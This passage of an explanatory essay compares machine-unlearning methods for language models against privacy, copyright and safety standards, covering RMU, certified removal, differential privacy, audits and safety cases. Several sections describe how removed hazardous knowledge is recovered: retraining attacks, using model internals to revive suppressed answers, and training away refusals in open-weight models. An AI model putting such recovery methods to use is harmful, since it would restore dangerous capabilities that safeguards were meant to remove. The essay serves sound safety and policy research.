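
RMU has done less well on newer models. Atil and colleagues score methods by multiplying forgetting by retained ability, after correcting both for guessing. RMU raised this score from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral-7B, by 0.01 on Olmo3-7B, and not at all on Llama 3.1 or Qwen 2.5. The researchers' own variant, which adjusts the direction of the activations and ignores their size, beat RMU on three of the four models but scored 0.00 on Llama 3.1. Given how the score works, that zero almost certainly means the variant reduced the model to guessing on general knowledge, though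 it had succeeded on another model of the same size.

The paper's main argument is that different targets need different objectives. When Atil and colleagues reused the objective for dangerous knowledge on toxic language, toxicity fell by only 2 to 3 per cent. A separate objective reduced it by 6 to 24 per cent. It first finds, in several layers, the direction v that best distinguishes toxic text from other text, and then minimises

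forget loss = average of the sum over layers of (M(x)·v)²

This removes the component in the toxic direction from the activations for toxic text. Their explanation is that a model retrieves facts in a fairly organised way, whereas a tendency to be abusive is spread across layers and points in a different direction in each. "Unlearning" covers removing both facts and tendencies, but evidence that a method works on one is little evidence about the other.

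### A low score with the answer still inside

On 25 November 2026 Anthropic published research on the internals of unlearned models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). The researchers tested 23 unlearned models on WMDP's cybersecurity questions in two ways. In the usual format, where a model picks a letter from A to D, some scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers then ignored the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

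The report describes two mechanisms behind the low scores. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts the calculation. The methods with the best conventional scores worked this way. In other models, including those produced by gradient ascent and NPO, the answer seems to form in the middle layers and the last layers suppress it. The researchers used access to the internals of models made by two of the methods to raise the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent.

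Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as methods intended for removal, but these results suggest that the methods mostly suppress information inside the weights. The information is still there, though this suppression is harder to bypass than an output filter because there is no separate program to switch off.

### Retraining as a test

The strongest test for an open-weight model is to retrain it and see how quickly the knowledge returns. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a version that separates recovery from new learning. The attacker retrains the model on some of the forgotten facts, and the researchers then test it on others that nobody could infer from the first set. If the model answers those correctly, the knowledge must still have been in the weights after unlearning. The model regained 88 per cent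 of the accuracy it had before unlearning.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) argue in *RepSelect* that existing removal methods damage ordinary abilities and are easy to undo because they change patterns of activation that the model also uses for ordinary text. When a model reads about dangerous biology, its strongest patterns are these shared ones, such as those for common words and general terms like "virus". Existing methods put 33 to 41 per cent of the measured change into the 50 strongest patterns, and an attacker's retraining works on the same ones. The RepSelect method weakens the shared patterns before calculating each update, so the change falls mostly on material specific to the forget set and only about 6 per cent goes into the top 50.

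Across three models and five datasets, RepSelect lowered the probability of forgotten answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five older methods, measured after retraining. General knowledge stayed within 1 to 2 per cent of the original. The older methods often had almost no lasting effect, so even a reduction 40 times as large can leave much of the knowledge in place. The attackers also had only a few hundred examples to retrain on. Still, the comparison is fairer than most, because every method was allowed to disturb the rest of the model by the same amount and the researchers tuned each one to withstand retraining.

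Sondej and colleagues avoided TOFU and MUSE because these benchmarks test knowledge that researchers first have to insert into the model, which may make removal look more robust than it is. The same problem may affect much of the evidence above, including the recovery rates for invented authors and postcodes. Knowledge that a model learned during its main training may be harder to remove than those experiments suggest.

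### Models that never learned

Filtered models have the best record of resisting retraining. *Deep Ignorance* reports on several models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on filtered data. They substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what existing defences applied after training could withstand. The paper reports no loss of unrelated abilities.

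The comparison makes sense because an attacker retraining an unlearned model only has to reconnect knowledge that the weights still contain, while one retraining a filtered model has to teach it the subject. But the 300 million tokens of retraining are less than a thousandth of the roughly 550 billion on which these models were trained, so someone with more data and money could retrain them for longer. A 6.9-billion-parameter model is also small, and a much larger one might infer more from the harmless science that the filter leaves in.

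The method that confines dangerous knowledge to removable weights falls between the two. Anthropic reports that restoring the removed capability took seven times as much retraining as it did after traditional unlearning. The researchers used ordinary biology from Wikipedia in place of dangerous knowledge. They tested the method on small models, so it is not yet known whether the advantage holds at the scale of a commercial model.

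Filtering the training data, however carefully it is done, does not stop a model from using information it is given later. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models could use the missing information when it was supplied in the prompt, as a search tool might do, because they had still learned to read and reason. The developer of a closed model can also filter prompts, search results and answers, but with an open-weight model, filtered training can at most make the user find the information elsewhere.

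## What can be certified, and to whom

Unlike a test, a mathematical guarantee can cover attacks that nobody has tried. The guarantees researchers have developed for privacy and copyright limit how far a model can differ from one that never had the data. Such a limit works well for a person who wants her data erased and less well for a music publisher, but it does little for an evaluator worried about pathogens. In every case, the developer also has to convince people who cannot see what happened on its computers.

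### Privacy guarantees made before training

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Let A be a training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set T of possible models,

P(A(D) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ T)

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. If ε were zero, no record would affect the model, so it could not learn anything. Many methods meet only a looser version of the guarantee, which adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side to allow for rare failures.

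Developers usually achieve this by capping each record's effect on every update of the weights and adding random noise. Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights that was released in September 2025. Its guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and covers any one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose a woman's phone number appears in one such sequence, and a model trained without it would guess the number once in ten million attempts. VaultGemma would then produce it at most about 7.4 times in ten million, since e² is about 7.4. If the number appeared in three sequences, the exponent would rise to 6 and the limit to about one in 25,000. The true rates may be far lower than these limits. The protection also reduces performance, and Google reported that VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

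Researchers disagree about whether such a model still needs unlearning. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) argues that nobody needs to worry about removing data that a model never memorised. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) objects that every record still contributes a little to the model, and that forgetting a record requires it to contribute nothing. Guo and colleagues have the better argument under the EDPB's test, because the Board asks whether the likelihood of extraction is insignificant, not whether every trace is gone. The developer would still have to delete the number from its stored training data. Xu and colleagues point out that differential privacy does not carry out a later removal request.

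### Certified removal

Guo and colleagues apply the same kind of limit to deletion after training. Let M be the removal method and x the record to remove. M achieves ε-certified removal if, for every dataset D, record x and set of models T,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D without x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

The numerator is the probability that training on everything and then removing x produces a model in T. The denominator is the probability that retraining without x produces one. T could be the set of models that give the woman's number when asked. If retraining produces such a model 1 per cent of the time, then at an ε of 1 unlearning does so between about 0.37 and 2.7 per cent of the time. At an ε of 5, the upper limit is 148 per cent, which excludes nothing because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent.

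Because T can be any set, the limit holds for every attack on the new model, including attacks on the weights. It does not protect against someone who also has the old model. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) cites studies in which attackers compared a model before and after unlearning to infer or reconstruct the deleted records. This is a serious problem for open-weight models, whose earlier versions stay in circulation.

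Guo and colleagues built their method for linear classifiers, which make decisions from a weighted sum of the inputs. The training loss of such a model has a single lowest point, like a bowl, and deleting one record moves that point slightly. The method estimates the move in one step:

new weights = old weights + H⁻¹Δ

Here Δ is the deleted record's contribution to the slope of the loss, and H is the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. The new weights end up close to those of the retrained model, but they can still reveal that the record was used in training. Guo and colleagues describe a model with a separate weight for each record. Retraining without a record would leave its weight at exactly zero, so even a tiny nonzero weight shows that the record was there.

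A random term added to the loss during the original training hides what the removal leaves behind, so a developer has to prepare for removal before anyone requests it. The possible error grows in proportion to the number of removals, so a certificate that is sound for one request may be too weak after hundreds. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) reduces the noise required by fitting it to the record being removed, but its results are for ridge regression, another linear method.

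### Retraining only part of a model

A developer can get an exact guarantee with less computation by limiting which parts of a model each record can affect. In SISA training, introduced by Bourtoule and colleagues, the developer divides the dataset into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. After a deletion request, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained the record. The developer also trains each model on its shard in slices, saving the weights before adding each new slice, so retraining can start from the last save before the record was added.

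With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this method made removal 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of shopping records, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image dataset, removal was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, because each model learned from too little data. Starting from an already trained model reduced that loss to about two points. But the guarantee then does not cover the data used to train the starting model, and most of a language model's knowledge comes from that data.

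*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses a related design for language models with up to 37 billion parameters. Each data owner trains a module on its own dataset, alongside a public model whose weights stay fixed. The combined model sends each token to a few of the modules. Anyone running it can remove an owner's whole dataset by dropping that owner's module, with no further training. This would suit a publisher that licenses an archive for a limited period, provided the public model had not already learned the same texts from the web. It would not help the woman, because her number is on scraped web pages, which would be part of the public model's training data.

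### How far certificates reach language models

The largest exact deletions from ordinary language models rely on detailed logs of training. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logged the order of the data, the random seeds and the learning rate at each step. To delete a record, the system returns to a checkpoint saved before the record first appeared and replays the rest of the run with a blank in the record's place. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the replay produced exactly the same weights as a separate run of the same calculation.

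The guarantee covers only the additional training that Abdullah X logged, so the system removed nothing the existing models had learned earlier. It also saved little time, taking 3,136 seconds to delete a random 5 per cent of the records, compared with 3,183 for the original run. To delete m records scattered at random through the run, the system must repeat on average about m/(m + 1) of it, even with ideally placed checkpoints. That is half the run for one record and 95 per cent for 20, so a developer that collected a few dozen erasure requests would save little time by not repeating the whole run.

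Methods that avoid replay usually need noise. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) examines an existing technique that can certify removal from any type of model by training it further on the retain set while adding noise to every weight. In a test on a small image classifier with ten possible answers, however, accuracy fell from 88 per cent to below 20 and did not recover. The paper's new version adds noise to one block of weights at a time and largely avoids this collapse, but its guarantee depends on an estimate of how far apart the original and retrained weights are.

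Dolgova and Stich also explain why a guarantee that takes little computation is hard to get. Suppose a method's certificate holds for any starting model, and the method produces a good model in far fewer steps than retraining. The developer could then start from random weights and, by the certificate, get a model almost as good, which would be a faster way to train from scratch. A method whose certificate holds for any starting model therefore cannot both guarantee a good model and be much faster than the best available retraining. The argument does not apply to certificates that assume a particular starting model, such as theirs.

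Even a correct proof may not describe the file that a developer releases, because computers round numbers and the errors accumulate over successive deletions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, check the file itself by calculating a strict upper limit on its distance from the retrained solution. They used features from a model with 3 billion parameters but certified only a small linear layer on top, leaving the model itself, and anything it had memorised, unchanged.

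Apart from retraining, none of these methods can certify that chosen documents have been removed from a large language model trained in the ordinary way. Certified methods require extra information or place conditions on the original training. According to *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), most practical methods for language models are not in this group.

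Auditors can still test how far a method is from a useful guarantee. Sarmasarkar and colleagues repeatedly trained models on data that included a random selection of batches, unlearned those batches, and tried to tell from the resulting model which ones they had used. The more often they guessed right, the higher the minimum possible value of ε. This minimum was very small for methods with a certificate, but often above 50 for methods without one, including gradient ascent. An ε of 50 would allow a probability to rise by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, which makes the guarantee meaningless. The tests used small images and Shakespeare's text. Such an audit can refute a claimed guarantee but cannot confirm one, because a better way of guessing might raise the minimum.

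Some researchers offer a weaker guarantee. Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning*, limit the average distance between the outputs of an unlearned classifier and those of the ideal retrained one. A limit on the average may not protect a particular person, because a model could match the retrained one on almost every prompt and still give the woman's number whenever someone asks for it.

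### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed a comparable guarantee for copyright in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). In US law, a claimant has to show that the defendant had access to the work, so they compare a model with one that had none. A model is k-near access-free if, for every protected work C, prompt x and output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

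where p is the model's probability of giving that output and safe_C is the probability under a model trained without the work. With k at 10 bits, an output with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under the safe model has at most 2⁻⁹⁰ under the protected one, still only about one in 10²⁷. The limit is much weaker for short outputs. A phrase that the safe model produces once in 4,096 attempts could appear in one answer out of four.

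A developer can build such a model by dividing the training data in half, with each protected work in only one half, and training a model on each. If q₁ and q₂ are their probabilities for an output, the combined model uses

p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the smaller probabilities over all possible outputs. One of the two models has never seen a given lyric, so it gives the full text a tiny probability, and the combined model can exceed that only by a factor of 1/Z. If the two models' probabilities overlap by 1/1,024, then k is 10. The guarantee is therefore strong where the halves teach the same things and weak where only one half covers a subject.

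Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran object in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) that guarantees such as near access-freeness confuse two areas of law. A privacy guarantee hides the influence of a record, whereas copyright encourages people to learn from works and restricts only the use of protected expression. If only one book in the training data reports a certain battle, a model trained without that book would have no source for the date, so a model that gives the correct date could break the limit without copying anything protected. Lawful outputs that rely on fair use or public-domain works could break it too. The objection is convincing against using near access-freeness to decide who has infringed, but has less force against a developer that adopts the limit voluntarily and accepts losing some lawful answers.

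Cohen proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) that the guarantee can also be too weak, since a near access-free model may still let a user copy a work verbatim. One weakness is that the definition limits each answer separately, so ten answers that each stay within 10 bits can together raise the probability of a passage by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, enough to turn one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ into a certainty.

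Cohen's alternative is modelled on the "clean room" that software companies sometimes use, in which engineers who have never seen a rival's code write a replacement for it. Here, the clean room is a setting where the model has never had access to the copyrighted work. If a user's behaviour over a whole interaction would be very unlikely to produce a copy there, the guarantee keeps copying unlikely with the real model. It doesn't protect someone who pastes in a lyric and asks the model to repeat it, because that would produce a copy in the clean room too.

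Cohen's standard handles GEMA's evidence against Suno better than a simple rule about prompts. GEMA supplied the lyrics of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" but no melody. In a clean room, those prompts would rarely have produced the original tune, so a model that met the standard would rarely produce it either.

### One song on a thousand pages

Cohen proves that differentially private training provides clean-room protection if the dataset is "golden", meaning that no protected expression appears in more than one record. Web datasets are far from golden. If a song appears in m documents, the factor in the differential privacy guarantee rises from e^ε to e^(mε). At a strict ε of 0.1 per document, the factor is 1.1 for one copy, about 2.4 million for the 147 documents in which Jha and colleagues found words from "Never Gonna Give You Up", and about 10⁴³ for a thousand documents. Google similarly warns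 that VaultGemma may well be able to supply a fact that many training sequences contain.

Copies weaken the other guarantees too. Under near access-freeness, if both halves of the data quote a song, neither model is safe. With SISA, if the 147 documents fell at random into 20 shards, there would be about a 99 per cent chance that every shard contained at least one of them, and the developer would then have to retrain everything. Even with a perfect certificate for deleting the official lyric page, with an ε of zero, the model could still recite the song because it had learned it from the other pages.

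A developer could repair this by treating every copy of a song as one record, but it would first have to find them all. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, models completed deleted passages from near-duplicates, which shows how easily such a search fails. The mathematics guarantees the removal of the copies the developer listed, but not that the list was complete.

### When the remaining data still teach the skill

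With dangerous knowledge, even a complete list may not help. Suppose a model enables 10 per cent of novices to carry out a hazardous procedure, and its developer removes 500 specialist papers. A model retrained on the remaining textbooks and ordinary research would still enable 9 per cent. Exact removal would achieve the same result, so the certificate would be valid although the danger had barely changed. The safety evaluator needs a claim about what the model can do, and comparison with a retrained model does not provide one.

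Developers can make such a claim in a safety case, as industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil already do. The developer divides the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence that a reviewer can challenge. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of argument for AI, including that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe and that controls around it would prevent one. A developer that says it has removed knowledge about pathogens is making the first kind of argument, while one that filters answers about them is making the second.

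An argument from inability requires more than a low score on WMDP. The developer has to specify who might misuse the model and with what resources, show that the model gives those people too little help to matter, and show that its testers tried as hard as a real attacker would. For an open-weight model, the developer also has to show that attackers could not restore the knowledge within their budget. A reviewer can reject the whole case by refuting one essential step, for example by finding a prompt that gets much better answers. Every stage depends on judgement, so the argument is weaker than a proof, but it addresses the right question, which is whether the model would meaningfully help someone misuse it.

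Outside evaluators matter because developers have an interest in finding their own case convincing. The EU code of practice generally requires signatories to have independent experts test models for systemic risk, but allows exceptions, for instance when a signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The experts can give the developer and the regulator a detailed report. The public usually gets only a summary, because a full account of the tests could help an attacker. People who could be harmed by a model's dangerous knowledge therefore have to trust the evaluators.

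Developers can measure resistance to retraining directly, but the result is useful only alongside the test conditions. *Deep Ignorance* reported the number of training steps and tokens that its filtered models withstood. A developer should also report how much of the skill returned and how much training a model that never had the skill needs to learn it. If such a model needs 10,000 steps and an unlearned model recovers the skill in 500, the unlearned model's weights probably still contained much of the knowledge. If both take about as long, further removal would gain little. A safety case for open weights also needs a margin for attacks that do not exist yet.

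### What an outsider can check

A developer may tell the woman that it has retrained its model without her data. She cannot confirm this by looking at the weights, even if the developer publishes them. Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that the same weights can result from different datasets, so no set of weights proves that a record was absent from training.

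At each training step, the program averages the adjustments computed from a small batch of examples and changes the weights by that average. A dishonest developer can search for another batch, without the woman's record, that has nearly the same average. By doing this for every step that used her record, it can produce a false log of a training run that never included her and ends with the existing model. The developer could then claim to have unlearned her data without changing any weights. Thudi and colleagues demonstrated such forgeries on standard models and datasets. They conclude that a developer can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it followed, and that outsiders must be able to inspect that procedure.

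The forgeries rely on the small errors that auditors allow because different computers round differently. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Baluta and colleagues proved that nobody could exactly forge the training steps they examined, which earlier work had classed as forgeable. They also found that small errors grow during training into clear differences between the final models. A log that an auditor can replay bit for bit is therefore much better evidence than one that only has to match approximately.

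Abdullah X's system keeps logs of this kind, but a dishonest operator who controls both the logs and the fingerprints that protect them can rewrite both. To prevent this, the developer would have to give the fingerprints to an outsider before training began. The logs can also create a privacy problem. They list every training record by an identifier, including deleted ones, so a developer that used people's names as identifiers would keep a list of everyone who had asked to be forgotten.

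Cryptography makes it possible to check the procedure without seeing the data. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its dataset and later supplies a proof that a stated program, run on the dataset minus certain records, produced the released weights. Anyone can verify the proof, and it reveals nothing else about the data. However, producing the proof is slow. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports taking 15 minutes to prove a single update of an image model with 10 million parameters. The larger Apertus model has 7,000 times as many parameters, and training a language model takes many thousands of updates.

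Such a proof also covers only the calculation. Zhao and colleagues note that proving an update ran does not show how much rounding error it accumulated. The proof would not reveal a second copy of the phone number under another record, or an older version of the model on another server.

Testing outputs takes fewer resources, and outsiders can do some of it themselves. For example, users can plant distinctive examples in their data and later check whether the model still reacts to them, but Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite research showing that a dishonest provider can cheat this test. The test also doesn't help someone whose details a crawler collected years ago, without any planted examples.

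Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, studied how much output tests can establish when no retrained model is available for comparison. They taught invented facts to language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, in 45 combinations of model and random seed, and trained reference models that never saw the facts. Only one of the 45 reference models met a set of fixed passing scores that had seemed reasonable, so an auditor who applied those scores would have rejected almost every model that lacked the information.

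Comparing the targeted facts with similar facts that the model had never learned worked much better. The original model failed this test in all 45 cases, and the reference model passed it in 44. But when Yang and Yeung merely lowered the scores of the forbidden answers, the altered model passed every output test in 12 of the 45 cases. An auditor can ask only a finite number of questions, and a developer that can predict them needs to suppress only those answers. Output tests can therefore show when an honest developer has failed to remove something, but they cannot certify removal by a developer that is trying to cheat.

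### Seals and standards

Under Articles 42 and 43 of the GDPR, an accredited body or a data protection authority can certify a company's processing operations for up to three years. Certification is voluntary, and the company remains fully responsible for complying with the law. In 2022 the European Data Protection Board approved Europrivacy as the first European Data Protection Seal. A certifier could check that a developer records erasure requests, answers them within a month and deletes the data from its files. No approved scheme appears to set a test for removing personal data from a model's weights, and a certifier would struggle to write one while authorities disagree about whether weights contain personal data.

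International standards have a similar gap. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, so a certificate shows that the organisation has suitable processes, not that a particular model has lost a particular fact. ISO/IEC 27555 gives guidance on deleting personal data, mainly through policies on which data to delete and when.

The US standards institute NIST publishes detailed guidance on making data on storage devices unrecoverable. It includes a sample certificate on which a technician enters the device's serial number, the method of erasure and how someone verified the result. A developer could complete this certificate after wiping a hard disk that held a song, but could not do the same for a model trained on the song, because there is no agreed method for removing the song from the model or for checking that it has been removed.

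## Whether one set of techniques can meet all three standards

A developer facing demands from the woman, the publisher and the evaluator would save a lot of work if one procedure could satisfy all three. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* contains the most developed argument that no procedure can. In it, Bogen and colleagues describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do, and apply them to privacy, copyright and safety.

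### Five mismatches

Bogen and colleagues point out that suppressing outputs does not replace removing training data, because the information may stay in the weights and affect other answers. If a law explicitly requires removal, a method that cannot guarantee it would probably fall short. How much this matters depends on the complaint, so suppression may meet some demands even though it cannot meet all of them. A music publisher may be content with a closed model that never outputs its song, but someone who objects that a company used her data without consent gains little from a filter on the answers.

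Removing training data does not guarantee suppression either, and much of the difficulty is choosing what to remove. To stop an image generator from drawing Spiderman, a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of him it can identify but miss pictures of people dressed as him for Halloween. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form would ruin the model. The Mickey Mouse pictures from CommonCanvas support this argument for characters, and Liu and colleagues' deletion experiments support it for text that exists in many versions. Bogen and colleagues' other example, a phone number, is less convincing. After the developer has deleted every copy, a model might still generate the number, but only about once in ten million attempts even with the area code in the prompt. Removal works well for a string that nobody can guess, provided the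 developer finds every copy.

The next mismatch is between a model and its outputs, which also depend on what the user types. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one patient's records but keeps those of similar patients. A user enters the patient's address and demographic details, and the model correctly infers something about her health. Deleting her records could not prevent this, but a rule that stops the model from guessing at a named person's health could, whether the guess came from memory or inference. This is a good argument against relying on removal alone, but not against combining it with control of the outputs.

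Bogen and colleagues also distinguish a model's outputs from what people do with them. The distinction matters most for safety, because a harmless answer can supply the one step a dangerous user was missing. It matters somewhat for copyright, since someone who generates a picture of Mickey Mouse and keeps it private is unlikely to be liable. It matters least for the phone number, because the harm begins when a stranger receives it. Unlearning cannot control what users do with outputs, but uplift trials can measure it.

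Finally, unlearning can affect more than its target. Ren and colleagues describe research in which training a model to forget one subject, such as theft, made it also withhold related material, such as bomb-making. A safety evaluator might welcome this, but the copyright equivalent would be a model that is trained to forget one song and stops discussing the whole genre. Unlearning to meet one standard can also affect whether a model meets another. RC Trust reports Ivan Habernal's warning that unlearning may change a model's behaviour elsewhere, including aspects of its safety. However, damage to general knowledge can be small, as it was in the RepSelect tests.

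The mismatches are a strong reason to doubt that any single technique can satisfy all three regimes, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a shared set of techniques could, because most of them are gaps in one technique that another could fill.

### What the methods share

The formulas for gradient ascent and NPO are the same whatever the reason for a removal request. Researchers have applied them to information about invented people, the Harry Potter books and hazardous knowledge by changing the forget set and the retain set. A developer could therefore use one training program, one procedure for protecting general ability and one team for all three kinds of removal.

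The same program can work better on some targets than on others. In the MUSE tests, a method could stop a model from reciting a text but leave most of the facts in place. The developer would have to adjust the settings for each target and might need a different objective.

Filtering data before training is a better candidate for a shared method. A program scanning the dataset can search for phone numbers by their format, songs by long matching passages, and dangerous biology with a trained classifier. Material that the filter catches never affects the weights, so an attacker can't recover it from them. The *Deep Ignorance* filter added little to the compute needed for training, and pattern searches for phone numbers would add little more.

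Some developers already filter training data for legal reasons. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI told a court in New York that it had used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' websites. A blocklist is easy to apply, but it also excludes facts that copyright doesn't protect and misses articles copied to other sites. Filtering is also too late if the model has already trained on the data, as it usually has when a complaint arrives.

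### GRAIL and the order of requests

In *GRAIL*, Kim and Han (2025) tried to handle privacy and copyright together in an existing model. They started from four sets of data: personal information to remove, personal information to keep, copyrighted text to remove, and text to keep because it was in the public domain or its use was fair. They then looked for the weights that mattered most to each set by measuring how strongly each weight responded when they replaced the correct answers with random ones.

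GRAIL first freezes the weights that matter both to material the model should forget and to material it should keep, along with the weights that matter to what it should keep in both domains. It then changes only the remaining weights, using gradient ascent on the two forget sets and ordinary training on the two retain sets.

Freezing helps because the two domains rely on many of the same weights. Kim and Han compared the 10 per cent of weights most relevant to each set and found an overlap between domains of up to 34 per cent, measured as the number of weights in both groups divided by the number in either. For groups of equal size, a 34 per cent overlap means that about half the weights in each group are also in the other, compared with about a tenth if the groups were unrelated.

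Because of this overlap, the order of requests matters. When the researchers removed only personal data from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it also lost 27 per cent of the copyrighted items that they had not yet tried to remove. When they removed the copyrighted text first, the model still answered 85 per cent of the questions about personal information it was supposed to keep. That fell to 47 per cent after they also removed the personal data marked for removal. When they combined all the data in one run without GRAIL's freezing, the model answered 61 per cent of those questions.

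The table compares GRAIL with Memflex, the best earlier method in the experiment, which chooses whole layers to change and not individual weights.

| Method | Personal data forgotten | Other personal information kept | Copyrighted text forgotten | Permitted text kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memflex | 94.4% | 72.8% | 98.2% | 89.0% |
| GRAIL | 90.7% | 85.3% | 98.8% | 93.9% |

GRAIL kept more of the permitted material, but it also left more of the personal data in place. The model still gave about 9 per cent of the answers it was supposed to forget, compared with under 6 per cent for Memflex. A developer concerned about general usefulness may find this trade-off worthwhile, but the people whose data appears in the remaining answers are no better protected than before.

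Kim and Han report a perplexity above ten billion on copyrighted text, which raises a different problem. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and choosing at random among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would score 32,000. The changed model therefore gives the targeted text a far lower probability than random guessing would. As a result, it doesn't resemble a model retrained without the text, and an observer could easily identify what the developer had targeted.

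The experiment's setup also made removal easier. The researchers taught the model the targeted material through a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to an existing model, and made their changes only in the adapter. Deleting the adapter would have removed everything they had taught. Text that a model learned among trillions of other tokens is not held in a separate set of weights that can be deleted. Kim and Han did not include dangerous knowledge or try to recover what the model had forgotten. GRAIL is therefore evidence that a developer can coordinate two kinds of request, but it does not show that the result would satisfy either regime.

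### Common tools and separate tests

Bogen and colleagues recommend evaluating each unlearning technique against a specific legal or policy regime, and using it alongside other measures such as filters, licences and rules on acceptable use. A developer could use the same program to try to remove the woman's phone number and the publisher's song, but it would have to test whether the model still gives the number in any wording, and whether it still reproduces protected expression from the song.

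They also advise judges and regulators to decide what counts as a reasonable effort. If a developer has removed the data it could identify and suppressed related answers, an authority might accept that, even if the model occasionally produces something similar. This standard works better for a phone number or a song than for instructions for a weapon. A regulator can order a developer to fix a rare leak of a lyric and pay damages, but neither remedy would help much after an attack that killed thousands of people.

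They argue that nobody should expect a model that can do "everything but X". They borrow the point from the computer scientist Ed Felten, who called the equivalent belief about computers the fallacy of the almost-general-purpose computer. A machine as limited as a toaster can't design a bioweapon, but one that can combine ideas in new ways can often reconstruct a missing idea. The argument is convincing for broad skills but much less so for arbitrary details such as a stranger's phone number, which a model can't work out from general ability.

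Ren and colleagues question whether complete removal is necessary. They point out that no theory guarantees that existing methods of adjusting a language model's weights achieve it. They argue that suppression may be enough in many commercial products if the model does not reproduce the targeted knowledge "under expected usage conditions". They still want researchers to pursue removal, partly because it would improve understanding of how models store knowledge.

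Their answer is right for much ordinary use, but testing under expected conditions is the wrong approach for a dangerous capability, because evaluators are worried about the few people who will use the model in unexpected ways. Ren and colleagues also suggest that data protection law may demand removal while harmful knowledge may need only suppression. That division works for some closed models, but not for an open-weight model, because anyone can train away its refusals.

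None of the three regimes clearly requires complete removal, in the sense of matching a model retrained without the data. The EDPB asks whether the likelihood of extraction is insignificant, the Munich court asked whether the lyrics were reproducible, and safety evaluators ask how much the model helps an attacker. A developer can therefore meet a standard while some trace of the data remains in the weights, and can fail one even if its model matches the retrained model perfectly.

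### Three demands on one closed model

The table covers three techniques, each used alone, on the closed model subject to the demands of the woman, the publisher and the evaluator. It assumes that users can only send prompts, and that the developer has found and deleted from its stored dataset the main lyric sites, a set of specialist papers on pathogens and every page with the phone number.

| Technique | Data protection: a phone number | Copyright: a song's lyrics | Safety: know-how about pathogens |
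|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the listed documents | **Met.** The new model has no source for the number and can only guess it. | **Not met.** The model can learn the words from quotations, parodies and other copies missing from the list. | **Not met.** Textbooks and ordinary research can still teach much of the same skill. |
| Suppression by fine-tuning | **Legally undecided.** Authorities disagree about whether weights contain personal data, and none has set a test for how hard recovery must be. | **Legally undecided.** The answers may be free of the lyrics, but courts disagree about copies in the weights. | **Not met.** Determined users can find prompts that get round the training, so a model above a capability threshold needs further safeguards. |
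| Output filter | **Legally undecided.** The French authority may accept a robust filter if retraining is disproportionate, while German authorities say filtering is generally not erasure. | **Met for the answers, legally undecided for the weights.** A filter can block the lyrics but cannot remove a copy from the model. | **Met under developers' own frameworks**, if the filter resists sustained attack and the developer controls access and protects the weights. |

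No technique meets all three standards, and the most expensive one meets only the standard for the phone number. A developer could do better by filtering outputs immediately, adjusting the weights where testing shows that this helps, and leaving the listed documents out of the next training run. This combination would probably satisfy the evaluator and give the woman and the publisher most of what they want, though the legal questions about the present weights would remain.

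Publishing the weights would change much of the table, because users could discard the filter and undo most fine-tuning. Neither method could then meet the safety standard or be a convincing answer on the EDPB's reading of data protection law. Retraining would still work for the phone number. For dangerous knowledge, the developer would have to remove whole subjects from the training data, not just a list of papers, then test how easily an attacker could teach the model what was missing.

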